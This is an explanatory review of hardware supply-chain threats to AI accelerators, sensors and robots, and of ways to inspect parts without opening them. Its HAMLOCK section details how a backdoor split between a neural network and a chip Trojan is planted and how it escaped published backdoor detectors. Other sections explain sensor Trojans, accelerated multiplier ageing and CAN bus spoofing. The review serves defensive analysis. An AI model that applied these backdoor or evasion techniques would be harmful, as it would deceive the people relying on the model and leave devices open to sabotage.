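*DeepSteal* (2021), a paper on stealing weights from a computer's memory, notes that encrypting the traffic would counter the published Hermes attack, because Hermes reads unencrypted packets. NVIDIA has offered an encrypted mode for its data-centre GPUs since the H100, but operators have to turn it on. An eavesdropper can then see only how much data passes and when.

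Link encryption protects a model only in transit. The weights still sit in memory, which was DeepSteal's target, and link encryption does not address an interposer on the host's memory. DeepSteal also notes that other researchers have worked out a network's structure from a chip's power draw or radio emissions, which link encryption would not hide. Encryption is useful only if the host is sure which device holds the key at the other end. If the accelerator itself contains a Trojan, it decrypts the weights as usual and the Trojan can read them.

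### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

A neural network that classifies images computes a final score, called a logit, for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest logit. A backdoored network answers correctly unless the image contains a mark the attacker has chosen, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. For example, a face-recognition system might accept a stranger who wears a certain sticker. Normally the whole backdoor is in the network's weights, so a careful buyer who has the model file has some chance of finding it.

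Researchers have been moving parts of such attacks into hardware since at least 2018, when Wenshuo Li and colleagues published one called Hu-Fu. They trained a network with a hidden sub-network inside it, and the chip used only the sub-network's weights when someone switched the attack on, often through a physical wire. In one network, the sub-network took up five of the nine weights in each small image filter. Using the wire required access to the device while it was running. In the same year, Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao described another design, a Trojan that checks the values of a small share of the network's neurons for a pattern that matches one particular input.

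*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) makes the hardware part of the attack much smaller by having the model detect the mark. A neuron's output, or activation, is a = σ(w·x + b), where x is its inputs, w its weights, b a constant and σ a simple function. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and changes its weights so that it responds only to the part of the image where the mark would be. The attacker then adjusts b so that the activation exceeds a threshold when the mark, a square of 3 by 3 pixels, is present, but not on normal images. The rest of the network is unchanged and hardly depends on this neuron, so the model still gives the right answer even on marked images.

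The chip contains the other half of the attack. Computers store an activation as a sign bit, an exponent that gives its rough size, and a longer string of bits for the exact digits. The Trojan only has to check the sign bit or exponent of the chosen neuron, which takes a few logic gates. When the value crosses the threshold, a second small circuit raises the logit of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

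A defender could look for odd neurons in the first layer, so Amgain and colleagues also tested a version with three altered neurons in three randomly chosen layers. This Trojan acts only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds. The attacker needs about 100 normal images to set it up. The table below gives this version's results on four standard image datasets, which range from handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB) to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet).

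| Images | Network | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy of altered model | Attack success without the Trojan | Attack success with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.9% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 93.0% |

The single-neuron version succeeded every time on all four collections. It lowered accuracy only a little on the simple tasks but by almost three percentage points on ImageNet. A customer who measured the model's accuracy before handing it over and again on the finished device might notice a loss that large, but might also blame it on the conversion to new hardware, which often reduces accuracy somewhat.

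The attacker needs access to both the model and the chip. Amgain and colleagues describe a customer who sends a model to an outside firm, which builds a custom chip for it or loads it onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a programmable logic chip. In one version, the customer has downloaded a model that the attacker had already altered. In the other, the customer trained the model and the hardware firm alters it before installing it. The second version seems more plausible because the attacker only has to compromise one firm. The customer generally can't read the weights from the finished device to check them.

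The HAMLOCK attack passed every software check it was tested against, but some of those results are stronger evidence than others. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mark that changes a model's answers. It found nothing, which is unsurprising because no mark changes this model's answers until the model runs on the altered chip. MNTD, which looks for statistical oddities, also failed. But both tools also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that sits entirely in the weights, so passing them proves little. IBD-PSC and TED, which examine the network's behaviour on individual images, provide better evidence. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they scored between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA and about 0.5 against HAMLOCK.

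Several kinds of retraining and pruning (removing neurons that contribute little) did not remove the attack either. The single-neuron version still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time. This was true even when the defender knew the mark and trained the model on marked images, because the model already classified those images correctly and the training had no errors to correct.

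A customer can also test the finished device, where the backdoor is active. Amgain and colleagues ran two tools that need only the device's inputs and outputs, STRIP and BBCaL, and neither did much better than guessing. The same tools also did poorly against DFBA. A better test of the whole device might work, because the device gives wrong answers when the mark is present.

The claim that nobody could find the Trojan in the hardware has less support. Amgain and colleagues wrote the circuits in a hardware design language and used standard industry software to estimate their size and power use in an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but they did not make a chip. The three-neuron Trojan occupies about 100 square micrometres, which is 0.1 per cent of the area of their smallest accelerator and less than 0.004 per cent of the largest. It increased power use by 0.01 per cent in the largest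 accelerator but by 3.4 per cent in the smallest, which is harder to dismiss as normal variation between chips. They argue that tests of the circuit's logic and measurements of its power draw would miss a Trojan this small, but they didn't run any such tests or check whether images of a finished chip would reveal the extra gates.

Hardware also gives the attacker more control over when the backdoor works. In a small experiment, a Trojan that required two marks in different corners of the image always activated with both and never with only one. Amgain and colleagues also describe a counter that would keep the Trojan inactive until the device had run for a set time, so a self-driving car might begin to fail only after a certain mileage. Investigators would probably suspect a worn part before sabotage.

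A Trojan this small would be easy to fit into a data-centre accelerator. The chip in NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, about eight million times the area of the three-neuron Trojan. Targeting the right neuron is harder on a GPU, because software decides which of thousands of arithmetic units does each calculation, whereas a custom chip that runs one fixed model always calculates a given neuron in the same place. Amgain and colleagues argue that an attacker who also controls the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, could send the altered neurons to the units with Trojans. The accelerator's maker controls both the chip and the compiler, but a foundry controls only the chip.

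The paper's threat model excludes commercial GPUs and CPUs, which seems right for now. AI companies change their models often, and the attacker would have to alter every new version. All the tests used image classifiers with at most 1,000 possible answers. A language model writes its answer in many small pieces, so forcing one piece would usually do less harm than forcing a whole classification. The attack is much better suited to a camera or robot with a custom chip and a model that rarely changes.

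### Making the arithmetic wear out early

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Accelerators do this in multiply-accumulate units, which chips such as Google's TPU arrange in a large grid called a systolic array. Each multiplier contains many circuits called full adders, which add three bits. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes how an attacker could make these multipliers wear out early without adding any circuitry.

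Transistors slow down as they age. One of the main causes affects PMOS transistors, one of the two types in a normal chip. While a PMOS transistor's input is 0, electric charge gradually gets trapped inside it and raises its threshold voltage, the voltage it needs to switch, so it switches more slowly. After time t the threshold is V(t) = V(0) + ΔV(t), where the increase ΔV depends on the time under stress, which is the total running time multiplied by the probability that the input is 0. Chip makers set the clock slow enough to leave a safety margin for several years of ageing.

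The attack works because the order of inputs to an addition does not affect the result. If the attacker swaps the wires that carry bits B and C into a full adder, its output is still correct. But the adder's transistors are not arranged symmetrically, so the swap changes which of them receive more zeros. A full adder's three inputs have only six arrangements, so the attacker can simulate them all to find the one that puts the most stress on an already stressed transistor. Heidary and Joardar apply this first to the critical path, the chain of adders that takes longest to finish, because it limits the speed of the whole multiplier.

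The attacker must be able to change the design before the factory makes the chip. In Heidary and Joardar's scenario, one company designs the accelerator and tests the finished chips, but a dishonest foundry or supplier of licensed circuit blocks has rewired the adders. The chip passes the tests because it calculates correctly and is still fast enough. The attacker aims to make the hardware fail early, disrupt the owner's work or damage the maker's reputation, and gets no data from the attack.

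In detailed simulations of the attack in a commercial 22-nanometre process, rewiring all the adders on the critical path of a common type of 8-bit multiplier added 16 per cent to its delay after one year and 29 per cent after four, beyond normal ageing. For a faster design called a Wallace tree, the increases were 29 and 48 per cent. Rewiring only the most vulnerable quarter of the adders on the path still added 10 per cent to the common type's delay after four years. The effect persisted when transistor properties varied randomly across 50,000 simulated chips, as they do in real manufacturing.

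A slowed multiplier gives wrong answers only once the added delay exceeds the safety margin. Heidary and Joardar assumed that the maker had set the margin to cover the worst normal ageing over four years. On that assumption, rewiring every adder left the 8-bit multiplier too slow for 16 per cent of all possible input pairs after four years, and the 16-bit one too slow for 35 per cent. Rewiring only the critical path of the 8-bit multiplier left it too slow for 3 per cent. They compared this with two older ways to speed up ageing. Inserting extra circuits that distort the clock signal caused errors on 7 per cent of inputs, and having the foundry make some transistors slightly worse caused errors on 2 per cent.

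In the simulations, the neural networks' accuracy held steady for the first years, while the margin absorbed the delay, and then declined steadily. Darknet, an image classifier, lost 55 percentage points after four years with every adder rewired and 40 with only the critical path rewired. The largest loss in any test was 64 points. BERT, a language model, lost only about 15 points at classifying sentences as positive or negative. Random guessing gets half of those right, so the loss could not have been nearly as large, and Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks.

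These results depend on the safety margin. If the maker allowed for ten years of ageing, or the chips raise their voltage as they slow down, errors would appear much later, or perhaps not at all during the machine's working life. The simulations also covered only one ageing process. Leading data-centre chips use much smaller, differently shaped transistors that age differently, so the percentages may not apply to them. Nobody has yet made a chip with this alteration and aged it in a laboratory. Engineers can do this in weeks by running the chip hot and at a high voltage, so it would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether the attack works.

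If the attack does work, it would probably scale to a large chip more easily than HAMLOCK. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the chip will run or where the software places each calculation, because every model uses the multipliers. A designer typically draws one multiplier and copies it thousands of times, so a change to the original block reaches every copy. A dishonest supplier of that block is in the best position to make that change. Ordinary design software also swaps the inputs of adders to shorten wiring, so a reviewer would have trouble telling a malicious swap from a normal one. A foundry would have a harder time, because the moved wires would not match the designer's trusted layout.

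Designers could also use the simulation that finds the most harmful wiring to find the least harmful wiring. A company that did this for every licensed block before production would remove the attack and get chips that last longer. An owner whose accelerators already have the problem could detect it by periodically checking computed results against known answers. Because the multipliers are slow rather than broken, lowering the clock speed would make their answers correct again, but it would also reduce performance.

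## What can a tampered part do to a robot?

A robot's software chooses each movement using readings from its sensors and joints. If one of those parts sends false readings, the robot may move dangerously even though its software is unchanged. Researchers have demonstrated this weakness thoroughly on phones, which also combine a main processor with many small parts from other firms.

### Replacement phone screens

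People often break their phone screens, and many repair shops fit cheap replacements of uncertain origin. In *Shattered Trust*, Shwartz, Cohen and colleagues (2017) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested what a malicious replacement screen could do to an otherwise genuine phone, assuming that the repairer was honest and changed only the screen. Earlier that year, the same group had presented what they called the first practical attack on a modern smartphone through a replacement part, in *From Smashed Screens to Smashed Stacks* (Shwartz, Shitrit and colleagues, 2017).

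A touchscreen contains a touch controller, a small chip that locates the user's fingers and sends their positions to the main processor over an internal bus. A driver, which is software that handles one particular part, reads those messages on the processor. Programmers who write USB drivers expect that someone may plug in a malicious device, but the programmers of the touch controller's driver had assumed that any part inside the case must be genuine, so the driver checked very little of what it received.

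Shwartz and colleagues soldered thin wires to the touchscreen electronics of a Huawei Nexus 6P phone and connected a cheap microcontroller that could record touches and send about 60 false ones per second. It could do whatever a user can do by touch. It installed an app from Google's store in 21 seconds, and photographed the owner and emailed the picture in 14 seconds. It also recorded the pattern that unlocks the phone and drew it on an online whiteboard for the attacker to see. The display can stay dark during most of this. In another test, the microcontroller waited for the user to type a web address, then replaced it with a fake site's address in less than a second.

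Unlike these attacks, a complete takeover of the phone required a flaw in the driver's code. When the phone starts, the driver reads a list of functions from the touch controller. The fake controller sent a list too long for the memory the driver had set aside, and the excess overwrote a number stored nearby. This made the driver later read 210 bytes instead of at most four, and those bytes let the researchers run their own code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. With the help of a harmless-looking app from Google's store, they took full control of the phone in about a minute. A similar attack crashed an LG tablet with a different maker's touch controller, but the researchers did not develop it further.

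Google rated the flaw in the Nexus 6P as critical. A software update can correct such a flaw, but it does not stop the false touches, because each one is a valid message from the part that is supposed to report touches. A factory reset would not help either, because the malicious code is in the screen. Shwartz and colleagues proposed a small filter chip on the phone's main board to monitor the bus, but they did not test one in this paper. Such a chip could presumably reject an overlong message more easily than a plausible touch.

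The estimate that about 400 million phones contain replacement screens is weak. It comes from a survey in which 21 per cent of owners were using a phone with a cracked screen, and that doesn't show how many had replaced one. The experiment is good evidence because it ran on an ordinary phone with the maker's own software.

A robot is exposed to the same two kinds of attack. A joint could send a malformed message that exploits a flaw in the robot's software, or a well-formed message that gives the wrong angle, which can work even if the software has no flaw.

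### Sensors with a hidden trigger

A tampered sensor can also falsify a reading before sending it. With their SenTrojan circuits, Wang and colleagues altered the analogue part of the sensor, where the measurement is still a varying voltage. The converter then turns the false voltage into an ordinary number. Digitally signing the sensor's messages would not help, because the sensor would sign the false value.

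Researchers have misled sensors without altering them. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid robot security, describes experiments in which sound at the right pitch shook drones' gyroscopes until the drones became unstable. Such attacks depend on a weakness already in the sensor and usually work only while the signal continues. An attacker who can alter the sensor in advance can create the weakness and make the effect last.

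One of SenTrojan's two designs, the logic-rule-driven one, adds a small circuit that monitors the sensor's signal while drawing almost no current from it. The circuit checks whether the signal has the strength or frequency that the attacker chose, and whether it lasts a few seconds, longer than a typical factory test. If both are true, a switch replaces the sensor's output with a fixed value or short-circuits its power supply. An electronic latch can hold the switch in place after the signal stops. If the sensor can't detect the attacker's signal, the attacker adds a component that can, such as a light detector hidden in a temperature sensor.

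In the physical-effect-driven design, the attacker changes or adds a single component, or only lengthens a wire, so that a normal imperfection of the circuit takes the place of a separate trigger circuit. For example, an amplifier cannot produce a voltage above its supply, so it cuts off the peaks of a very strong vibration. Normally it cuts the top and bottom of the wave equally, so the average stays the same and the sensor's filter removes the vibration. If the attacker makes the amplifier cut off one side sooner, the average shifts, and the filter passes that shift on as a steady reading. Another version adds a diode, which recovers speech hidden in ultrasound much as an old radio recovers speech from a broadcast. An investigator might mistake such a change for a manufacturing defect or a cheap component.

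Wang and colleagues report results for 14 sensors of six kinds, covering 13 different models because one microphone model appears under both designs. They tried each trigger 50 times.

| Sensor | Models | Trigger | Success rate | Effect | Change in power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 | Laser light | 82–100% | Reading forced close to darkness | 0.8–7.4% |
| Temperature, with added light detector | 2 | Light | 96–100% | Reading fixed at a false low value | 0.5–13.6% |
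| Temperature, with longer wires | 1 | Radio signal | 96% | Reading moved up or down | 0.6% |
| Microphone, silenced | 2 | Ultrasound | 96–98% | No sound recorded | 8.7–10.2% |
| Microphone, false speech | 1 | Ultrasound | 100% | Hidden commands recorded as speech | 7.8% |
| Infrared | 2 | Ultrasound | 94–96% | Person missed or falsely reported | 0.6–6.7% |
| Pressure | 1 | Ultrasound | 96% | Reading forced to zero | 3.9% |
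| Inclination | 2 | Sound | 98–100% | False tilt | 15.9–16.5% |

Without the trigger, each altered sensor's output matched an unaltered sensor's by more than 97 per cent. No Trojan activated by accident when the researchers monitored the light sensors for 72 hours and played ten hours of recorded sound to the microphones. The lowest success rate, 82 per cent, was for a light sensor whose casing weakened the laser.

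The microphone results matter most for robots that take spoken orders. With the Trojan, an attacker could silence one microphone model from 5.1 metres away, compared with 0.5 metres when the same signal was used on an unaltered microphone. In the false-speech version, three commercial speech recognition systems from iFlytek, OpenAI and Microsoft recognised the hidden commands every time, while an unaltered microphone recorded only noise. A hidden command also made a car's voice assistant open a door. But in one of the two recognition tests, the researchers fed the signal into the amplifier by wire, which is easier than sending it through the air.

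The inclination sensors measure tilt through acceleration. Sound at the frequency where the sensor vibrates most strongly produced a false tilt of up to 159 degrees in one altered model and 26 degrees in the other, while unaltered sensors gave correct readings under the same sound. When Wang and colleagues then fed a false tilt of 30 degrees into a flight simulator, the controller tried to correct it and rolled the aircraft until it lost height.

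Tampering with the temperature sensor required only longer wires, with no extra component. A radio signal shifted its reading by −11.6 to +27.1 °C, compared with −2.2 to +5.6 °C with short wires. Chemical plants and factories often use long sensor wires for ordinary reasons, so an inspector would have trouble identifying them as sabotage. This also suggests that radio signals could already easily disturb some untampered installations. In a robot, a temperature reading that stays falsely low could hide an overheating motor.

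The Trojans can also destroy the sensor. In one light sensor, the short circuit heated the added switch above 170 °C, and removing the trigger and restarting the sensor did not make it work again.

Wang and colleagues tested no robot. A real pressure sensor controlled the brakes of a simulated car, which hit a simulated obstacle, and the aircraft was simulated entirely in software. They bought ordinary sensors and built most of the Trojans on separate circuit boards, so they have not shown that the circuits would escape a buyer's inspection. However, they built one microphone with its Trojan on a single small board, where the added circuit took up about 6 by 2 millimetres. They used laboratory amplifiers and signal generators to trigger the light sensors from one metre and, in the main trials, the microphones from 20 centimetres.

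Power draw could also reveal some Trojans. Wang and colleagues emphasise that drift, noise and response time changed by less than 5 per cent on average, but the power draw of the two inclination sensors differed from normal by about 16 per cent. They point out that power draw varies in daily use anyway, and that a microphone can use more than twice as much power in a noisy room as in a silent one. But a buyer could compare several sensors under the same conditions, where a 16 per cent difference would be fairly easy to see.

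Both inclination sensors output an analogue voltage, which someone at a repair bench can alter. Many robots instead use inertial sensors with the amplifier and converter built into the same chip, so an attacker would probably need access to the chip's design or factory to insert the Trojan there.

### Motors, drives and the shared bus

A joint actuator usually contains its own microcontroller, which runs the motor and reports to the robot's main computer. If someone alters its firmware, the actuator can imitate other parts wired to the same CAN bus, because the bus does not check who sent a message.

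Each CAN message starts with an identifier for the kind of message, such as the position of the left elbow. Every device on the bus receives every message and uses the ones it needs. Each message also carries a checksum to detect errors caused by electrical noise, but the sender calculates it, so a false message also passes the check. A tampered wrist could therefore send a false elbow position or a command to the elbow's motor.

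A tampered part can also keep the others off the bus by constantly sending top-priority messages, because when two devices transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. The genuine elbow would still try to send its own position, and software that checks for contradictory reports might notice the attack. Car thieves already exploit this weakness by connecting a small device to a car's CAN wiring and sending the messages that would normally follow the detection of a valid key.

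An altered drive can change a robot's movements directly because it controls its own motor. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of the safety of embodied AI (AI that senses and acts through a physical machine), Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker who controls the drive can override commands from the robot's AI model and disable the drive's limits on speed, torque and current. Even if the planning software has checked its command for collisions, the motor can then make a different movement.

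Feng and colleagues also report that a device placed on the line to a servomotor can intercept and change the motor's commands, much like an interposer on an accelerator's link. By analogy, they suggest an attacker could release a joint lock while the robot is carrying a heavy load. Their section on motors mostly describes what such attacks could do and gives few measurements.

In the best-known experiment on an industrial robot, Davide Quarta and colleagues attacked the controller of an ABB IRB 140, a factory arm, in 2017. According to Surve and colleagues, the operator's handheld terminal accepted firmware that the maker had not signed. The researchers installed altered firmware that survived a restart and showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing. They also changed controller settings, which made the arm unstable and less accurate, and altered its program so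 that the arm moved differently while the display looked normal.

Quarta and colleagues attacked the controller's software rather than swapping a part, but anyone who supplied or repaired the controller or the handheld terminal could install the same changes before the robot reached its owner. The false display is particularly worrying because factories often rely on a person to notice problems.

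### From a false joint angle to a fall

The harm from a false reading depends on how the controller uses it. A simple joint controller calculates

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) − D × measured speed,

where K sets how strongly the motor corrects an error and D slows the movement down so that the joint doesn't overshoot. The measured angle comes from the encoder. Suppose that a tampered encoder on an elbow adds 5 degrees to every reading, and that the target is 30 degrees. When the elbow really is at 30 degrees, the controller receives 35 and pushes it back. Ignoring gravity, the elbow comes to rest at 25 degrees, where the reading is 30 and the error is zero.

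The robot's log then shows that the joint reached its target exactly. If the hand is 60 centimetres from the elbow joint, a 5-degree error puts it about 5 centimetres from the right place (0.6 metres × 0.087, the size of 5 degrees in radians), which is enough to miss a cup or press a tool into someone's arm. Feng and colleagues describe a further effect when an AI model plans the movements. The wrong movement changes what the camera sees, and the model chooses its next action from that.

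A frozen reading is more dangerous than a constant offset. If the encoder reports 25 degrees however the elbow moves, the gap between the target and the reading stays at 5 degrees, and the motor keeps pushing in the same direction. Most controllers calculate speed from the same encoder, so the measured speed is zero and so is the damping term, which should slow the joint. The elbow accelerates until it hits something or a separate limit cuts the power.

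The drive also needs the encoder to run the motor, because it has to time the current in the coils to match the position of the motor's magnets. In a typical motor, the torque falls with the cosine of the timing error, which is the encoder's error multiplied by the number of pairs of magnetic poles. In a motor with 14 pairs, an encoder error of 6.4 degrees at the motor shaft becomes a timing error of about 90 degrees, which leaves almost no torque. With a larger error, the motor pushes backwards. Behind a gearbox that turns the joint once for every ten turns of the motor, 6.4 degrees at the shaft is only about 0.6 degrees at the joint, which a check on the joint's position would probably ignore.

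An error of a few degrees at the ankle can make a humanoid fall. If the error tilts the body by 5 degrees and the centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the ankle, the centre of mass moves about 7 centimetres sideways or forwards. The robot begins to topple when its centre of mass is no longer over its feet. An inertial sensor in the body would detect the tilt, and its reading would conflict with the encoder's, so the outcome depends on which reading the software gives more weight.

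False readings can make a walking robot fall. In a study described by Surve and colleagues, Shi and colleagues added small errors to the inertial readings of ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, over many successive control cycles. The robot fell in 87 per cent of trials, even though it had a fallback controller. Shi and colleagues inserted the errors into the data without altering the hardware. SenTrojan produced false readings with altered hardware but did not involve a robot. Neither study therefore shows an altered sensor making a robot fall.

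Correct readings can also cause a fall if they arrive late. Another study that Surve and colleagues cite used ROBOTIS OP3, a small research humanoid that updates its balance 1,000 times a second. The robot fell when competing software tasks delayed its balance controller. A tampered part could presumably cause a similar fall by sending its messages a few milliseconds late. Surve and colleagues note that walking robots often run their control loops in less than 10 milliseconds, so a security check that takes longer can only help investigators afterwards.

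### Batteries and mechanical parts

None of the 39 attacks that Surve and colleagues collected used a replacement motor, drive, encoder or battery in a robot. They mention experiments in which a nearby magnetic field disturbed magnetic encoders, but those encoders were genuine. Someone may have published an attack using a replacement part that they missed, since Surve and colleagues searched for work on humanoid and service robots and left out studies purely about industrial automation. But the evidence that swapped joints and batteries are dangerous is still mostly reasoning and attacks against other machines.

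A modern battery pack contains a small circuit that monitors the cells, estimates the remaining charge and disconnects the cells if they overheat. A tampered circuit could cut the power at a chosen moment, which would make a humanoid collapse, or report a full charge when the battery was nearly empty. It could also fail to disconnect overheating cells, which might cause a fire. In the closest experiment that Surve and colleagues describe, researchers could make a wireless charger overheat and overcharge devices by varying the electricity supplied to it. Surve and colleagues suggest that humanoids with external power adapters could be vulnerable to a similar attack, but they did not test this.

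The exploding pagers in Lebanon show how dangerous a battery could be if a state used it as a weapon, but most robot owners are more likely to encounter a badly made battery or charger. Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation in which the safety-testing company Underwriters Laboratories obtained 400 phone chargers in eight countries and found substandard hardware in nearly all of them.

In the nearest published case to a sabotaged robot part, Sofia Belikovetsky and colleagues altered the design file for a 3D-printed drone propeller so that the printed part had a hidden weakness. It looked normal on inspection but broke in flight, and the drone crashed. A gear or a leg joint could presumably fail in the same way. A cryptographic identity check would not detect the defect, because the part has no chip to authenticate. The robot would need to detect the damage from its movement, or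 someone would need to test the part's strength before fitting it.

### Security scores for humanoid robots

Surve and colleagues also tried to measure how well robots resist attack. They searched for papers from 2015 to 2025, found 530 and kept 89. From these they drew 39 attacks and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers, from motors and sensors at the bottom to conversations with people at the top. They then scored three humanoids. Agility Robotics' Digit scored 79.5 per cent, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9 per cent, and SoftBank's Pepper, a social robot, 39.9 per cent.

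Each attack has a severity, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks that can't apply to a particular robot drop out. Each defence has a number for how well it works against each attack and another for how fully the robot's maker has implemented it. Multiplying the two gives that defence's coverage, e. The combined coverage of all the defences against one attack is

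1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e₃₅).

The robot's score is the average of this figure over all the attacks, with severe attacks counting for more. A score of 79.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 79.5 per cent of attacks would fail.

The formula assumes that the defences fail independently, so it tends to overstate the protection that many weak defences give a robot. Ten defences that each cover 25 per cent of an attack would together cover 94 per cent. In practice, one event, such as the theft of a maker's signing key, could defeat several at once.

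The inputs are also uncertain. Surve and colleagues took them from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, and did not try to break into the robots. A score based on documentation would miss a flaw such as the undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1. Makers who publish little about their security may also get lower scores than they deserve. Surve and colleagues recalculated the scores 1,000 times while varying the inputs by up to 25 per cent, which gave margins of about 3 to 4 points. Modest errors in the estimates would therefore not change the order of the three robots, but this test can't establish that a robot with a higher score is harder to attack.

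Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities. A simpler robot may score higher only because it lacks the parts that attackers could target. They recommend using the scores mainly to find the weak layers within one robot, and report that protection of the physical layer was consistently weak. Three assessments based on documents are not enough to support their conclusion that humanoid security is "fundamentally inadequate" for safe work around people.

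## Can a part be checked without opening it?

Most buyers want to test a part and still be able to use it, and several methods allow this. The table starts with those that need the simplest equipment and ends with software tests, which are cheap but work only on GPUs.

| Method | What it measures | Golden reference | Catches a counterfeit? | Catches altered hardware? | Catches bad firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
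| Markings and microscope | Lettering, surfaces, layout | Photographs or a genuine part | Often | Only visible changes | No |
| X-ray | Shapes inside the package or board | Image of a genuine part | Often | Extra components, but not extra transistors | No |
| Electrical tests | Function, speed, current, voltage | Datasheet or measurements of genuine parts | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Power and radio signals | Current or radio waves during a fixed task | Recordings of good devices with the same firmware | Probably | If the change is large enough | If the bad code runs during the test |
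| Board impedance | Electrical response of a board that is switched off | Genuine boards from each batch | Often | On the board, but rarely inside a chip | No |
| GPU performance | Timing and rounding of calculations | Known results for that model, or an earlier recording of the same GPU | If the GPU is the wrong model | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Markings, X-rays and electrical tests

Repairers found the fake RTX 4090s mostly by eye, and factories automate the same kind of inspection. *A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects* (2022) describes a typical machine, in which motors move a camera over the part and a program lists the position and type of each defect. Such a machine can detect wrong lettering or an extra chip on the surface of a board, but the camera can't show what is under a chip.

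X-rays can inspect a chip that is still soldered to its board, as *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) points out. An X-ray image shows the outline of the silicon, the wiring of the package and the solder underneath, so it would probably have exposed the dummy GPUs without anyone removing them. Ordinary X-ray machines don't show individual transistors, so they can't find a Trojan built into the chip. X-ray ptychography can map transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a synchrotron, a research machine the size of a building. Whole boards are also difficult to X-ray because the mounted components disturb the image, as *FPIC* (2022) notes.

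Infrared light is a cheaper way to look inside some chips. Silicon is transparent to certain infrared wavelengths, and makers mount many large chips face down, so an infrared camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the silicon. The image is too coarse to show single transistors in a modern chip, but it can show whether the chip has the right size and arrangement of large blocks. An inspector would first have to remove an accelerator's heat sink.

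Electrical tests check whether a chip works, how fast it runs and how much current it leaks when idle. Recycled chips tend to be slower because their transistors have aged. A counterfeiter could try to hide this by ageing other transistors to match, but *Silicon Dating* (2020) notes that this would require a similar amount of permanent wear in each one.

Checking only that the chip works is much weaker. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) warns that counterfeits can pass the first functional test and then fail early, which fits ERAI's finding that most suspected counterfeits with a reported electrical result had passed. The paper also suggests that a test for counterfeit memory should catch many counterfeit microcontrollers and programmable chips, because these usually contain memory.

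The main inspection standards come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. AS6081 covers how independent distributors, who sell parts outside the makers' authorised channels, should buy and inspect parts and quarantine suspect ones. AS6171 is for test laboratories and describes test methods, including visual inspection, X-rays, sound waves that reveal gaps inside a package, electrical tests and opening a few samples. The laboratory chooses its tests according to the risk from the supplier, the part and the product that will use it.

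SAE wrote both standards to find counterfeits, such as recycled, re-marked and cloned parts, not well-hidden Trojans or altered firmware. A laboratory that follows them might notice a crude alteration, but a buyer who receives a clean AS6171 report has learned little about sabotage.

### Power and radio signals

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, so its current rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the program it runs. If a part draws current differently from good parts while doing the same task, its hardware or firmware may be different.

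In January 2026 Thummala and colleagues at Cornell University tested a way to check a chip without opening it. They used an Atmel XMEGA128D4, a small microcontroller that might monitor a drone's battery and switch on its motors. A low-cost measuring board supplied the chip's clock signal, sent it 16 bytes to encrypt and recorded its power draw during the encryption. The researchers made 2,000 recordings with the original firmware and used 1,600 of them to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce fake recordings and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.

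After training, the researchers used the second network's score to measure how unusual a new recording was, and set the alarm threshold with the other 400 clean recordings. Training without tampered examples matters because a buyer can't collect examples of every possible attack.

The researchers then loaded firmware with four malicious changes. The first ran an extra calculation when the first input byte had a certain value, the second flipped one bit of every encrypted result, the third added a delay after each encryption, and the fourth added a hidden command that revealed a secret. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of clean recordings, the model detected 93.2 per cent of the recordings from tampered firmware. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected 97.1 per cent.

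When each change was tested alone, with false alarms at 1 per cent, the model caught every recording with the extra calculation and 99.8 per cent of those with the delay, but only 53 per cent of those with the flipped bit. It never caught the hidden command, because the test never ran it. A power test can only check code that runs during the measurement, and a competent attacker would try to keep malicious code from running then.

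Some of these figures are less informative than they look. The flipped bit makes every encrypted result wrong, so an ordinary test against a known answer would find it at once. The paper's claim that the altered firmware still gave correct results can't be true of that change. Thummala and colleagues do not report how many recordings contained the byte that activates the extra calculation, so the perfect score may apply to an active Trojan rather than a dormant one.

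The result for the hidden command is also odd. At the 5 per cent setting, the model flagged none of these recordings, although it should have flagged about 5 per cent of them even if it could not distinguish them from clean ones. A change in recording conditions between sessions could explain this, and could also have affected the other results.

The biggest limitation is that every recording came from one chip in one session. Thummala and colleagues describe 93.2 per cent as the share of tampered devices caught, but it is the share of recordings caught. Good chips of the same type draw slightly different amounts of power, and an experiment on one chip can't show whether the model would mistake that difference for tampering. All the tampering was in firmware, including the change that the paper calls a hardware Trojan.

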